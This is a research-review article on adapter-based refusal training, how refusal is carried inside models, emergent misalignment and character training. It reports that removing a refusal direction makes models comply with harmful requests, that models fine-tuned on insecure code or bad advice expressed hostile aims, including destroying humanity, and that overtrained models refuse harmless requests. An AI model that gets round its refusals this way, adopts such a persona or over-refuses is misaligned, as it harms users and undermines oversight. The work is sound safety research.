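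Researchers often measure over-refusal with XSTest, which includes 250 harmless requests that look harmful. Using this test, In and colleagues found that the 7B, 8B and 14B DeepSeek models refused 29.2%, 18.8% and 14.8% of the harmless requests after training on DirectRefusal, compared with less than 1% before. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's adapters might have caused more or less over-refusal, but they were trained on the same kind of data, with no harmless examples.

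Another experiment by In and colleagues shows that a model can score well on reasoning tests and still refuse far too many harmless requests. They trained rank-16 adapters on their own data, in which the model first assesses whether a request is harmful. When the data contained no harmless requests, the 7B and 8B models refused about 84% of the harmless XSTest requests. Yet their average scores on math and programming were 69.8 and 58.7, compared with 72.6 and 58.1 before training. These models would have done very well on the kinds of tests that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used.

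Adding harmless examples reduced over-refusal. With 100 of them in a set of 1,000, over-refusal fell to 31.6% for the 7B model and 14.0% for the 8B model. With 500, it fell to 2% or less, but both models then complied with more than 73% of harmful requests. A set of 3,000 examples balanced the two much better, with over-refusal at 2.4% for both models and harmful responses at 10.4% and 4.7%, respectively.

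López-Ávila and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. The most cautious version reduced harmful responses on general safety tests from 26.26% to 0.14%, but raised refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 2% to 74%. After training with *ThinkSafe*, which also used rank-32 adapters, the same model refused only 1.2% of these harmless requests. An adapter's rank is therefore a poor predictor of how precisely a model will refuse.

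López-Ávila and colleagues taught the model a finer distinction by adding pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. On new pairs, the model refused 4.16% of the harmless requests, down from 32.94%, and 87.72% of the harmful ones, down from 91.88%.

A model that always refuses direct harmful requests may still fail to refuse when it has to infer that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of the 7B DeepSeek model on harmful goals hidden in long texts. Both always refused when the text stated the goal in one place, but they refused less reliably when they had to piece it together from fragments, even though they also refused 36.4% and 41.2% of harmless XSTest requests. No comparable test of rank-1 adapters seems to exist, so it is unclear whether such a small adapter can teach a model to refuse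 when the harm must be inferred.

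## Which parts of an aligned model carry its refusals?

The MLPs seem to carry most of the refusal behavior that safety training adds to a language model, while the attention layers supply the information that a request is harmful. The evidence comes from copying weights between models and measuring what each layer adds to the residual stream. The MLPs may carry more of the behavior partly because they are larger, and few experiments have tested what these findings imply for adapters.

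### The refusal direction

Harmful and harmless requests leave a safety-trained model in different internal states. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these states in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model they found a single direction in the residual stream that largely determined whether the model refused. Pushing a model's state along this direction made it refuse harmless requests. One model declined to describe the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction from a model's state made it refuse far fewer harmful requests.

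If one direction is enough to produce refusals, a rank-1 adapter could teach refusal by adding that direction to the model's activations whenever a request looks harmful. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's results with rank-1 adapters fit this explanation.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities, and finds that their directions differ. But pushing a model along any of them led to a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which the paper attributes to a core of internal features shared by all the kinds. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two other studies that revise the single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families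 of directions that can each produce refusals. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

A direction in the stream doesn't show which weights produce it, because every attention and MLP block adds to the same stream.

### Copying refusals from one model to another

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for the weights that carry refusals by copying some of a safety-trained model's weights into a model with the same architecture that was not safety-trained. They used two pairs of models. The first was the 7B DeepSeek reasoning model and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of it trained on about 15,000 safety examples. The second was Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-trained relative, saferlhf_ultra_sft.

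Three of their four benchmarks contain harmful requests. From each of these, they kept 30 requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. A perfect transplant should therefore restore close to 30 refusals on each. The table shows how many refusals each type of matrix restored when they copied it in every layer.

| Model pair | Benchmark | Attention copied | MLPs copied |
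|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | SGXSTest | 2 | 17 |
| DeepSeek | AdvBench | 10 | 27 |
| Llama | TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 |
| Llama | SGXSTest | 0 | 4 |
| Llama | AdvBench | 0 | 17 |

The MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. When Zong and colleagues repeated the test on the DeepSeek pair with 100 new requests, the MLP weights restored 61 refusals and the attention weights restored 8.

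Transplanting the MLPs also transferred mistaken refusals. On 100 harmless requests that RealSafe had wrongly refused, the model with RealSafe's MLPs refused 33 and the model with RealSafe's attention weights refused 2. The MLP transplants also caused some refusals on the fourth benchmark, OR-Bench, which contains only harmless requests.

The Llama pair may not isolate safety training. Zong and colleagues describe the safety-trained model as a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B's instruct variant, but they name the other model only as Llama-3.1-8B. If that is the pretrained base model, the transplanted weights also contain everything the model learned from Meta's instruction training.

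### Do the MLPs win because they are larger?

In the DeepSeek model, the MLP matrices hold about 204 million weights per layer and the attention matrices about 29 million, a ratio of seven to one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio is about four to one. Copying all the MLP matrices therefore replaces many more weights than copying all the attention matrices, and Zong and colleagues did not control for this difference.

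They also copied the MLPs in blocks of four layers, which allows a rough comparison with attention at equal size. In the DeepSeek model, one such block has about 815 million weights, and the attention matrices of all 28 layers together have 822 million. On the set of 100 harmful requests, single MLP blocks restored between 4 and 13 refusals, and attention restored 8. On the three smaller sets, the average MLP block restored 3.6, 2.4 and 6.7 refusals, and attention restored 5, 2 and 10. Attention thus restored about as many refusals as a typical set of MLP weights of the same size.

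In the Llama pair, two MLP blocks are about as large as all the attention matrices. The best two blocks the researchers' search found restored 4, 1 and 2 refusals on the three benchmarks, and the attention matrices restored 5, 0 and 0. Size could therefore explain much of the gap in both model pairs.

But this comparison may underrate the MLPs. Copying a single block separates it from the MLPs it was trained with, whereas the attention transplant kept all the attention matrices together. In the Llama pair, the eight MLP blocks restored a total of three refusals on TwinPrompt when copied one at a time, but 21 when copied together. A better test would copy an equally large part of the MLPs from every layer.

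### The block at layers 8 to 11

Zong and colleagues used a greedy search to find out which MLP layers matter most. The search starts from the model without safety training and adds the block of MLP layers that restores the most refusals, then repeatedly adds the block that helps most in combination with those already added. They ran one search for each combination of model pair and harmful benchmark. In all six searches, the first block added was layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0), roughly a third of the way through each model.

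On its own, the block restored at most one more refusal than the next-best block in each search, and in two searches it tied for first. The researchers broke ties by counting other safe answers. On the 100 requests, it restored 13 refusals, compared with 11 for the next-best block.

The counts are also noisy because the models' outputs are partly random. In the OR-Bench results, three searches on the DeepSeek pair ended with the same complete MLP transplant, and the resulting model refused 3, 3 and 6 of 30 requests. A lead of one refusal therefore means little by itself. The searches' agreement on the first block is better evidence. If each first block had been picked at random, all six searches would agree about once in 25,000 tries, although searches on the same pair of models aren't fully independent.

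Depth had a less consistent effect in larger transplants. When the researchers copied both attention and MLPs in half of the layers, the second half of the DeepSeek model restored 44 of 100 refusals and the first half restored 24, even though the first half includes layers 8 to 11. In the Llama pair, the first half restored 18, 2 and 10 refusals on the three benchmarks, and the second half restored 0, 2 and 0.

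Adding more safety-trained weights did not always restore more refusals. On TwinPrompt, six of the DeepSeek model's seven MLP blocks restored 24 refusals, but all seven restored 19. Layer 8 alone restored 3, 5 and 6 refusals on the three benchmarks, while layers 8 and 9 together restored 2, 3 and 2. Some of these drops may be noise, but such drops appeared in five of the six searches, which suggests that a block's effect depends on which other blocks are added with it.

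### Recognizing harm and writing the refusal

A transplant shows which weights carry refusals, but not how those weights work. To study this, Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured what each attention and MLP block adds to the residual stream. They compared 18 base models with their instruct versions, drawn from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and ranging from 1 to 27 billion weights.

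The first test measured how well a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests using only the output of one attention or MLP block. In all 36 models, the classifier did better with attention outputs than with MLP outputs on average across layers, and the difference was largest in the early layers. Adding the attention output to the residual stream also made the two kinds of request easier to separate, but adding the MLP output did not.

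Then they measured how far each block moved the model toward a refusal. For a state h of the stream, they calculated the score that each token would get if the model went straight from h to the unembedding matrix. With z for these scores, the support for refusal is

R(h) = log Σ exp(z of refusal tokens) − log Σ exp(z of compliance tokens)

A block's refusal writing is R after the block minus R before it. Suppose the two lists contain only "Sorry" and "Sure", respectively, with scores of 1 and 3, so R is 1 − 3 = −2. If an MLP changes the scores to 4 and 2, R becomes 2, and the MLP's refusal writing is 2 − (−2) = 4. If its refusal writing on harmless requests is 1, its harm-specific writing is 4 − 1 = 3.

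In all 18 instruct models, the MLPs together wrote more of the harm-specific refusal signal than attention did. The MLPs' contribution to this signal increased from the base to the instruct version in every pair, while attention's increased in 12. The base models already contained readable information about harm, and the classifiers did not generally get better at recognizing it after post-training. Post-training mainly strengthened the step from that information to a refusal.

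Weng and colleagues compared refusal words with 16 matched lists of control words, because larger blocks might change all token scores more. In base models, the MLPs wrote about 1.1 times as strongly toward refusal words as toward control words, compared with 4.2 times in instruct models. The same ratio for attention rose from 0.77 to 1.63. The MLPs' larger role after post-training therefore reflects more than a general increase in their output.

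The choice of refusal words had little effect on the result. Using four word lists on three models, the researchers found more refusal writing in the MLPs than in attention in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-8B with one automatically chosen list, where attention was slightly ahead, 7.73 to 7.16.

### Blocking the effect of attention

These measurements alone don't show that the MLPs use the information from attention. Weng and colleagues used patching to test whether they do. They copied attention outputs from a harmful request into a run on a matching harmless request, which made some models refuse. They then repeated this patched run but restored the original outputs of some later MLPs. If the attention signal works through these MLPs, restoring them should undo much of the effect.

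The table shows how many of 100 harmless requests four models refused.

| Model | Normal run | Attention copied in | Later MLPs also restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In three of these models, restoring the MLPs removed most of the extra refusals. In Qwen3.5-9B, copying the attention outputs had no effect on refusals in the first place.

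The researchers also compared restoring MLPs with restoring attention in the same later layers, using new requests. Measured by the change in R, restoring the MLPs removed 26.5% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 79.4% in Qwen3-8B and 82.8% in Gemma4-12B. Restoring attention removed 19.2% of the effect in Gemma but increased it in Llama and Qwen.

This is good evidence for a path from attention to the MLPs, but the path is probably not confined to particular layers. Restoring randomly chosen later MLPs also removed 30% to 84% of the effect, though restoring the selected ones removed more. Zuo and colleagues found a similar path in ordinary instruction following, where adapters on attention also act largely through frozen MLPs.

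A model without attention can develop the same kind of refusal representation as a transformer. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studies Falcon-Mamba-7B, which moves information between tokens with a recurrent mechanism instead of attention. A classifier could recognize harm almost perfectly from that mechanism's output. The study also found that a rotation maps a transformer's refusal representation onto Falcon-Mamba's.

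### Refusal heads and safety neurons

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, describe a similar path but give attention a second role at its end. They looked for individual attention heads and neurons in six instruction-tuned models, using 51 pairs of requests that differed by only a word or so. For example, one request might ask how to make a bomb and the other how to make a model. They identified three kinds of component:

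- Harmful detection heads pay more attention to the differing word when it makes the request harmful.
- Safety neurons in the MLPs write along the refusal direction while the model generates a refusal.
- Refusal heads do the same from the attention layers, mostly late in the network.

Chu and colleagues tested the link between the detection heads and the refusal heads by copying the detection heads' output from harmful requests into runs on the neutral ones. In five models, this closed 39% to 71% of the gap between harmful and neutral requests in what the refusal heads contributed to the refusal direction. In Llama-3-8B, it closed only 18%, so most of the signal in that model may reach the refusal heads by another route.

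In Qwen3, the detection heads' signal was 0.276 for harmful requests, 0.082 for harmless requests that look harmful, and 0.019 for math problems, so the heads were not simply responding to difficult requests.

When the researchers strengthened the components, the models gave safe responses to an automated jailbreak more often. The average share of safe responses across the six models rose from 42% to 66% with stronger detection heads, 64% with stronger refusal heads and 72% with stronger safety neurons. A change limited to attention can therefore increase refusals too. The combined edits also made five of the six models refuse more harmless requests that looked sensitive. For Mistral-7B, refusals of these requests rose from 31.6% to 48.3%.

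Refusal heads are consistent with Weng and colleagues' findings. Chu and colleagues searched for heads that write along the refusal direction, and finding some does not show that attention writes more along that direction overall than the MLPs do. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies a small share of heads in reasoning models that instead push against refusal.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) reports seemingly stronger counterevidence. In four models, attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction, while the MLPs' contributions were smaller and more spread out. However, many small contributions can still add up to a large total. The study also derived its direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so the direction may partly represent harm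 itself, which attention recognizes well. And it measured only what happens before an intermediate layer, so it could not detect what the last MLPs contribute to refusal.

### Middle layers or late layers?

Zong and colleagues' searches tended to select layers about a third of the way through the model, but Weng and colleagues found that refusal writing was strongest near the end. In the median instruct model, the last quarter of the layers supplied 64% of the MLPs' positive refusal writing, compared with 23% in the base models.

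Both results can be right because they measure different things. Suppose a middle layer marks the stream when a request calls for a refusal, and a late layer turns the mark into higher scores for words like "sorry". If another model's late layers can already read the mark, copying the middle layer into it will produce refusals. Copying only the late layer will do little, because no mark reaches it. But R will barely change at the middle layer and jump at the late one.

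The transplants fit this account. Copying the last MLP block restored only 7 of 100 refusals in the DeepSeek pair, and copying either of the last two blocks restored none in the Llama pair. However, no one has directly observed such a mark passing from layers 8–11 to the end of the network.

The late-layer result is also less stable than the main comparison suggests. In that comparison, Weng and colleagues gave instruct models a chat format but measured base models at the end of the plain request. When they gave both versions the same text in six pairs, MLP refusal writing was still stronger in every instruct model, but the share of it in the last quarter of the network rose in only two pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B that share fell from 25% to 23%, and the layer with the strongest writing moved from 74% to 58% of the way through the network.

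*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a result between these extremes, finding that refusal in three models depends on a few consecutive layers between the middle third and the upper half of the network.

### What the pathway predicts for adapters

If attention detects harm and the MLPs turn that signal into a refusal, an adapter on either one could train a model to refuse. An attention adapter could strengthen the signal that reaches the frozen MLPs, while an MLP adapter could make the model respond more strongly to the existing signal. The table lists what each mechanism predicts and whether anyone has tested it.

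| Adapter | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | Teaches refusal if the frozen MLPs can already write refusals | Supported at rank 32 |
| Attention only | Works less well on a base model | Untested |
| Attention only | Acts largely through the frozen MLPs | Tested for ordinary instructions, not for refusal |
| MLP only | Teaches refusal without changes to attention | Supported at rank 1 |
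| MLP only | Helps less when attention fails to recognize the harm | Untested |
| MLP only | Can increase refusals of harmless requests that look harmful | Supported by one transplant, not compared across adapters |

The evidence for attention-only adapters comes from *ThinkSafe*, which trained Qwen3-8B to refuse using adapters on the query and value matrices. Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained, so its MLPs could probably write refusals before the adapter was added. Based on the pathway, attention-only adapters should work less well on a base model, but they might still succeed by writing the refusal themselves, as Chu and colleagues' refusal heads seem to do.

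*CLEAR* (2026) also puts a safety adapter on the query and value matrices, but adds a separate gate that estimates how risky a request is and scales the adapter's effect accordingly. The adapter trains only on safe responses to harmful requests. Since the gate already detects harm, moving the adapter to the MLPs would test which placement is better at producing the refusal.

The best evidence for MLP-only adapters is that Xue and Mirzasoleiman gained little by adding adapters on attention. Changing attention was therefore unnecessary in that setting, though changing attention alone might also have worked.

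Weng and colleagues found that wrapping a harmful request in another task weakened the model's recognition of harm. Other jailbreaks left recognition stronger, but the MLPs still added little refusal signal, so an MLP-only adapter should help more against this second kind. Comparing attention and MLP adapters of equal size on both kinds of attack would show whether the division between attention and MLPs matters in practice.

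The pathway also doesn't show at what depth in the network an MLP adapter would work best. If the final writing step were the main obstacle, adapters in the last quarter of the network should work best. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's comparison of depths, late layers worked less well than middle ones, but their late range included only four or five of the model's last twelve layers.

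## Can a low-rank adapter change a model's values?

A low-rank adapter, even one of rank 1, can change the advice and opinions a model gives on subjects the adapter's training data didn't cover. This goes further than a new skill or tone, but the change is usually uneven. The same model may give harmful answers to one kind of request and ordinary answers to another. No published experiment seems to have compared the effects of attention-only and MLP-only adapters on values, so the evidence on whether placement matters is indirect.

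### Values as consistent choices

A model's descriptions of its own values are a poor guide to its behavior, so researchers look for consistent choices across unrelated situations. A model trained to recommend reckless investments may have learned only to give bad financial advice. If it also recommends dangerous medical treatments and favors rule by AI, training has changed something more general.

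Betley, Tan and colleagues described a change of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version in 2026. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 answers to ordinary programming requests. The code in these answers had security flaws that the answers didn't mention. Afterward, the models sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o did this about 20% of the time. Some of the models' answers were misogynistic, and others expressed a wish to destroy humanity. When the requests gave an educational reason for wanting insecure code, the broader change mostly disappeared, so the flawed code alone can't explain it.

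Most later studies use the same eight open-ended questions. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes nonsense. By this measure, only about one in five of GPT-4o's answers was misaligned, so even this well-known case does not show a consistent change in values.

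### The same data with LoRA and full fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues also found the effect in an open Qwen coding model, using a rank-32 adapter on all linear layers. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tested whether full fine-tuning on the same data would have the same effect. They trained the base and instruct versions of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, each for one pass through the insecure code. Their adapters also had rank 32 and covered all linear layers. The adapters used a variant of LoRA that divides α by √r instead of r.

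With LoRA, 3.41% of the instruct model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.34% after full fine-tuning. For the base model, the figures were 1.84% and 0.06%. Adapters trained on secure versions of the same programs produced far fewer misaligned answers, so the flaws in the code contributed to the misalignment. Four more training runs of each kind confirmed the difference between the methods.

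Drake and Eberstadt then varied the adapter's rank for the instruct model. The last column shows how often the model wrote insecure code, the behavior in the training data.

| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Broad misalignment fell as the rank rose. Models trained on code sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, which would lower the figures in the first column, but misalignment also clearly fell among prose answers. The rate of insecure code was the same at ranks 1 and 32, so the model did not get steadily better at writing it as the rank rose.

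Each row comes from a single training run. In other experiments in the same study, rank-32 adapters gave rates of 3.41% and 4.75%, so small differences between rows mean little. The drop from 10.4% to 1.3% is much larger than this variation.

The learning rates were 0.00001 for the adapters and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so the adapters may have learned the coding task less thoroughly. But full fine-tuning did not go through a misaligned stage while learning the task. At the first checkpoint, after 11 steps, 6 of 800 answers were misaligned, and no later checkpoint had more. Trying three learning rates and up to three passes through the data didn't produce broad misalignment either.

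### Why would a smaller adapter change more?

Drake and Eberstadt propose that a small adapter reuses a persona, or character, that the model already contains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had found an internal feature of GPT-4o that corresponds to a misaligned persona and affects how often the model misbehaves. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) finds directions for character traits in a model's activations by comparing the average activations when the model shows a trait with those when it doesn't. Drake and Eberstadt calculated their persona direction similarly, by subtracting the average state during aligned answers from the average during misaligned ones.

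A narrow solution to the coding task would have to recognize a programming request and add a flaw that fits the program, such as giving every user access to a file or letting an attacker alter a database query. Learning to do this may take many directions, while moving the model toward a persona that doesn't mind causing harm takes only one. That single change could make all of these flaws somewhat more probable, but it would also change the model's answers about other subjects. On this account, a larger adapter or full fine-tuning has enough capacity for the narrow solution, so the persona isn't needed.

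To test this, Drake and Eberstadt measured how training changed the model's internal states and compared that change with the persona direction. The cosine similarity was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning. It was about zero for random directions. Full fine-tuning therefore moved the model slightly away from the persona, so its effect isn't simply what LoRA approaches as the rank rises.

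Pushing the original instruct model toward the persona lowered the training loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, so the training answers became more probable. After full fine-tuning, the slope was only −0.004, which suggests that pushing the model further toward the persona would no longer reduce the loss.

This evidence is only partly specific to insecure code. The slope on secure code was −0.37, so about 70% of the benefit did not depend on security flaws. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the model away from the persona, by about as much as training on insecure code did. And the direction came from models trained with LoRA, which may partly explain why it matches LoRA's changes better.

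If a rank-1 adapter falls short, the cause is probably too few directions in each matrix rather than too little storage. A rank-1 adapter on all layers of this model has more than 8 million parameters, which can store about 17 million bits at 2 bits each. The 6,000 examples would fill that only if each contributed about 2,800 bits. At roughly one bit per token, each answer would have to be about 2,800 tokens long, much longer than typical answers to short programming requests.

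### Adding and removing the persona

The persona direction affects behavior. Drake and Eberstadt took it from one model and added it to the activations of a second model that shared only its pretraining. This produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, averaged over three training runs, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own persona direction cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.

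There doesn't seem to be a universal misaligned persona. Drake and Eberstadt compared persona directions from models trained on insecure code and on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. After they corrected for directions in which all activations vary strongly, the similarity was 0.27 between the code and medical personas and 0.03 to 0.12 between the other pairs. When they repeated the training on code alone, the similarity between runs was 0.75 to 0.84.

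Interfering with the persona during training had opposite effects in two experiments. When a rank-32 adapter was trained on insecure code, removing the persona direction at every step reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, measured after the removal had stopped. But in full fine-tuning of a 7B model on bad medical advice, pushing the model away from its persona increased misaligned answers from 24.2% to 49.7%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated by moving the model more strongly toward the persona. *Persona Vectors* uses the same effect in reverse by adding a trait's vector during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn that trait.

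Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast mainly to the training data, but the type of intervention may matter just as much. Training can add back a fixed amount that researchers subtract along a direction, but removing the direction completely also removes anything training adds along it.

Presenting the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise in the training requests was even more effective, reducing the adapter's rate of misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. A low-rank adapter can therefore be trained on the same insecure code without causing broad misalignment. However, the model also learned less of the narrow behavior of writing insecure code, and the insecure share of its coherent code fell from 27.8% to 9.7%.

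### When full fine-tuning also misaligns

The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning doesn't appear when the training data is openly harmful advice. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 22% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1% after training on good medical advice. The share was 13.9% for risky financial advice and 6.4% for advice to take part in extreme sports. The sports advice was the most openly harmful of the three by a separate rating, so how harmful the data looks does not determine how often the model's answers are misaligned.

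Drake and Eberstadt suggest that bad medical advice is already close to the general persona, so even a model with room for a narrow solution adopts that persona. Their direct measure of this closeness was weak. The slope of the loss worked better and put the four datasets in the correct order, but four cases are too few to establish a rule.

The pattern on insecure code may also be specific to one model. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. Gemma-2-27B learned to write about twice as much insecure code but showed little broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns GPT-4o. The rank series is therefore good evidence that a rank-1 adapter can be enough to misalign a model, but it doesn't show that smaller adapters are generally riskier.

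Drake and Eberstadt did not train adapters on the medical advice, but other researchers have, using smaller models. Harmful advice often caused more broad misalignment in these models than insecure code did in Qwen2.5-32B, so the choice of data can matter more than model size.

### Five attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads involved in emergent misalignment. They used rank-32 adapters on attention and MLPs to train three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. On 168 prompts from other subjects, the medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

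For each model, they calculated a misalignment direction from pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the trained model into the original and measured how far this moved the original along that direction at layer 23. Three heads, one in layer 18 and two in layer 21, ranked in the top five of 368 by this measure in all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of even one head ranking in the top five in all three models would be less than 1 in 1,000.

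Next, they had the trained models write answers while replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers and, for comparison, the average for ten random sets of heads in the same layers.

| Training data | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
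| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent, so the heads seem to account for much of the effect, especially in the financial and sports models. But this test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers each. The aligned and misaligned answers used to find the heads all came from the medical model, and the three training runs used the same optimizer seed. New prompts and independent runs could give a different set of heads.

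Haseeb and Tahir also copied the three shared heads' outputs from one trained model into another. On average, this reproduced 59% to 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference between fixed answers. The heads therefore have similar effects in the three models, but this doesn't prove that they perform the same computation.

The study searched only attention heads, so it does not show that attention matters more than the MLPs. As with other patching results, the heads may also be passing on changes that the MLP adapters made in earlier layers.

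### Response length and confident wording

Some apparent changes in values may come from superficial features of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe answers to the same financial questions. They used either a single rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model. With either setup, the model became misaligned after training on risky advice.

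Answer length explains much of the apparent speed and permanence with which Rao and colleagues repaired the misaligned models. Just 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and another round of risky advice did not bring it back. But Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again. The difference in length does not explain why risky financial advice made the model give harmful answers about other subjects in the first place.

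Although the models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, they did not become much more likely to comply with the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, the set used in the refusal experiments. An adapter can therefore change what looks like a model's values while leaving most of its refusals in place.

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, examined which words in bad medical advice carry the effect. For each token in the training answers, they calculated

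log p(token with the adapter) − log p(token without it)

A high score means the adapter made the token much more probable. In a Llama model, the highest-scoring 1% of tokens included few medical terms and many words that express certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe". Masud and Parvez suggest that the harm may spread more through unjustified confidence than through the medical content.

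They then trained new, smaller models with rank-32 adapters. The text stayed the same, but the models received no training signal from the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. Misaligned answers fell from 8.6% to 0.4% in the Llama model and from 4.5% to 0.1% in a Qwen model. Leaving out the training signal from a random 40% of tokens did not reduce misalignment in either model.

This shows that the high-scoring tokens matter, but not that confidence is the reason. Words the researchers counted as confident made up only 5.3% of the text, so they were at most about an eighth of the tokens left out. High-scoring tokens also tend to be harder to predict, so leaving them out removed more of the training signal than leaving out random tokens. In Qwen, the link between high scores and confident words mostly disappeared when the researchers compared tokens that were equally hard to predict.

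Tone and content are also hard to separate in advice. An answer that calls a dangerous treatment "completely safe" expresses confidence and makes a false claim in the same words. A better test would give the same bad advice twice, once in confident wording and once in hesitant wording.

### How broadly the change spreads

If an adapter changed a model's values in the ordinary sense, we would expect the change to appear in many kinds of task. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), using three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They trained each adapter on harmful answers from one combination of subject and task, then tested the model on all twelve combinations.

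Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. When tutoring in any subject, a model trained on harmful tutoring gave many more harmful answers than one trained on harmful critiques. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both can involve telling the user what to do. The prompt also mattered, because a question about a risky investment leaves more room for a plausible harmful answer than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics.

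These differences have two possible explanations. The adapter may have taught the model a harmful way of performing a task, which the model then applies to new subjects. Or it may have changed a general tendency that some tasks give little opportunity to express. The same pattern appeared in an artificial language where every task had an aligned and a misaligned answer, so a lack of opportunity can't fully explain it.

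Training on good answers reversed the change more uniformly. For almost every combination of tasks, aligned examples from a single cell reduced misalignment to nearly zero, even when the harmful training had used another task. But these tests don't show whether the models would have resisted further harmful training. Rao and colleagues' results are also a reason to check whether the aligned answers were longer.

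Askin and colleagues also passed misalignment from one model to another without harmful training examples. The misaligned teacher and the student had both started from the same aligned model. In ordinary SFT, the student trained on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied only the probabilities it assigned to the student's tokens. The student became misaligned under both methods, and more strongly under on-policy distillation. So filtering the text of training examples can't rule out this kind of change.

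### Training a character on purpose

Developers also use fine-tuning to give models chosen values and personalities, which they call character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of this process in *Open Character Training*. They gave each of three models, with 4 to 8 billion weights, 11 different characters. Most of the characters were defined by their manner, such as sarcastic or poetic, but three had more to do with values: one put human flourishing first, one loved all living beings, and one secretly tried to cause harm.

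The training had two stages, both using rank-64 adapters:

- In the first stage, a larger model answered questions while following about ten statements describing the character. DPO then trained the smaller model to prefer these answers to its own.
- In the second stage, the smaller model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, then trained on them.

To measure the result without asking the models to describe themselves, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits and not to reveal which. Another model judged from the answer which trait the first had chosen. Repeating this 25,000 times with about 150 traits gave a ranking of each model's preferences. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three were trained on the loving character. Training also made the models less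 likely to choose traits that opposed the character, although the statements described only desired behavior.

The characters were fairly robust. The researchers tested whether a model would return to its character when the conversation already contained an ordinary answer by the original model. A classifier that recognizes the 11 characters scored 0.95 out of 1 on Llama's next answer, compared with 0.79 after the first training stage alone. When a prompt told models to stop role-playing, those with full character training also kept their character more reliably than those following written instructions.

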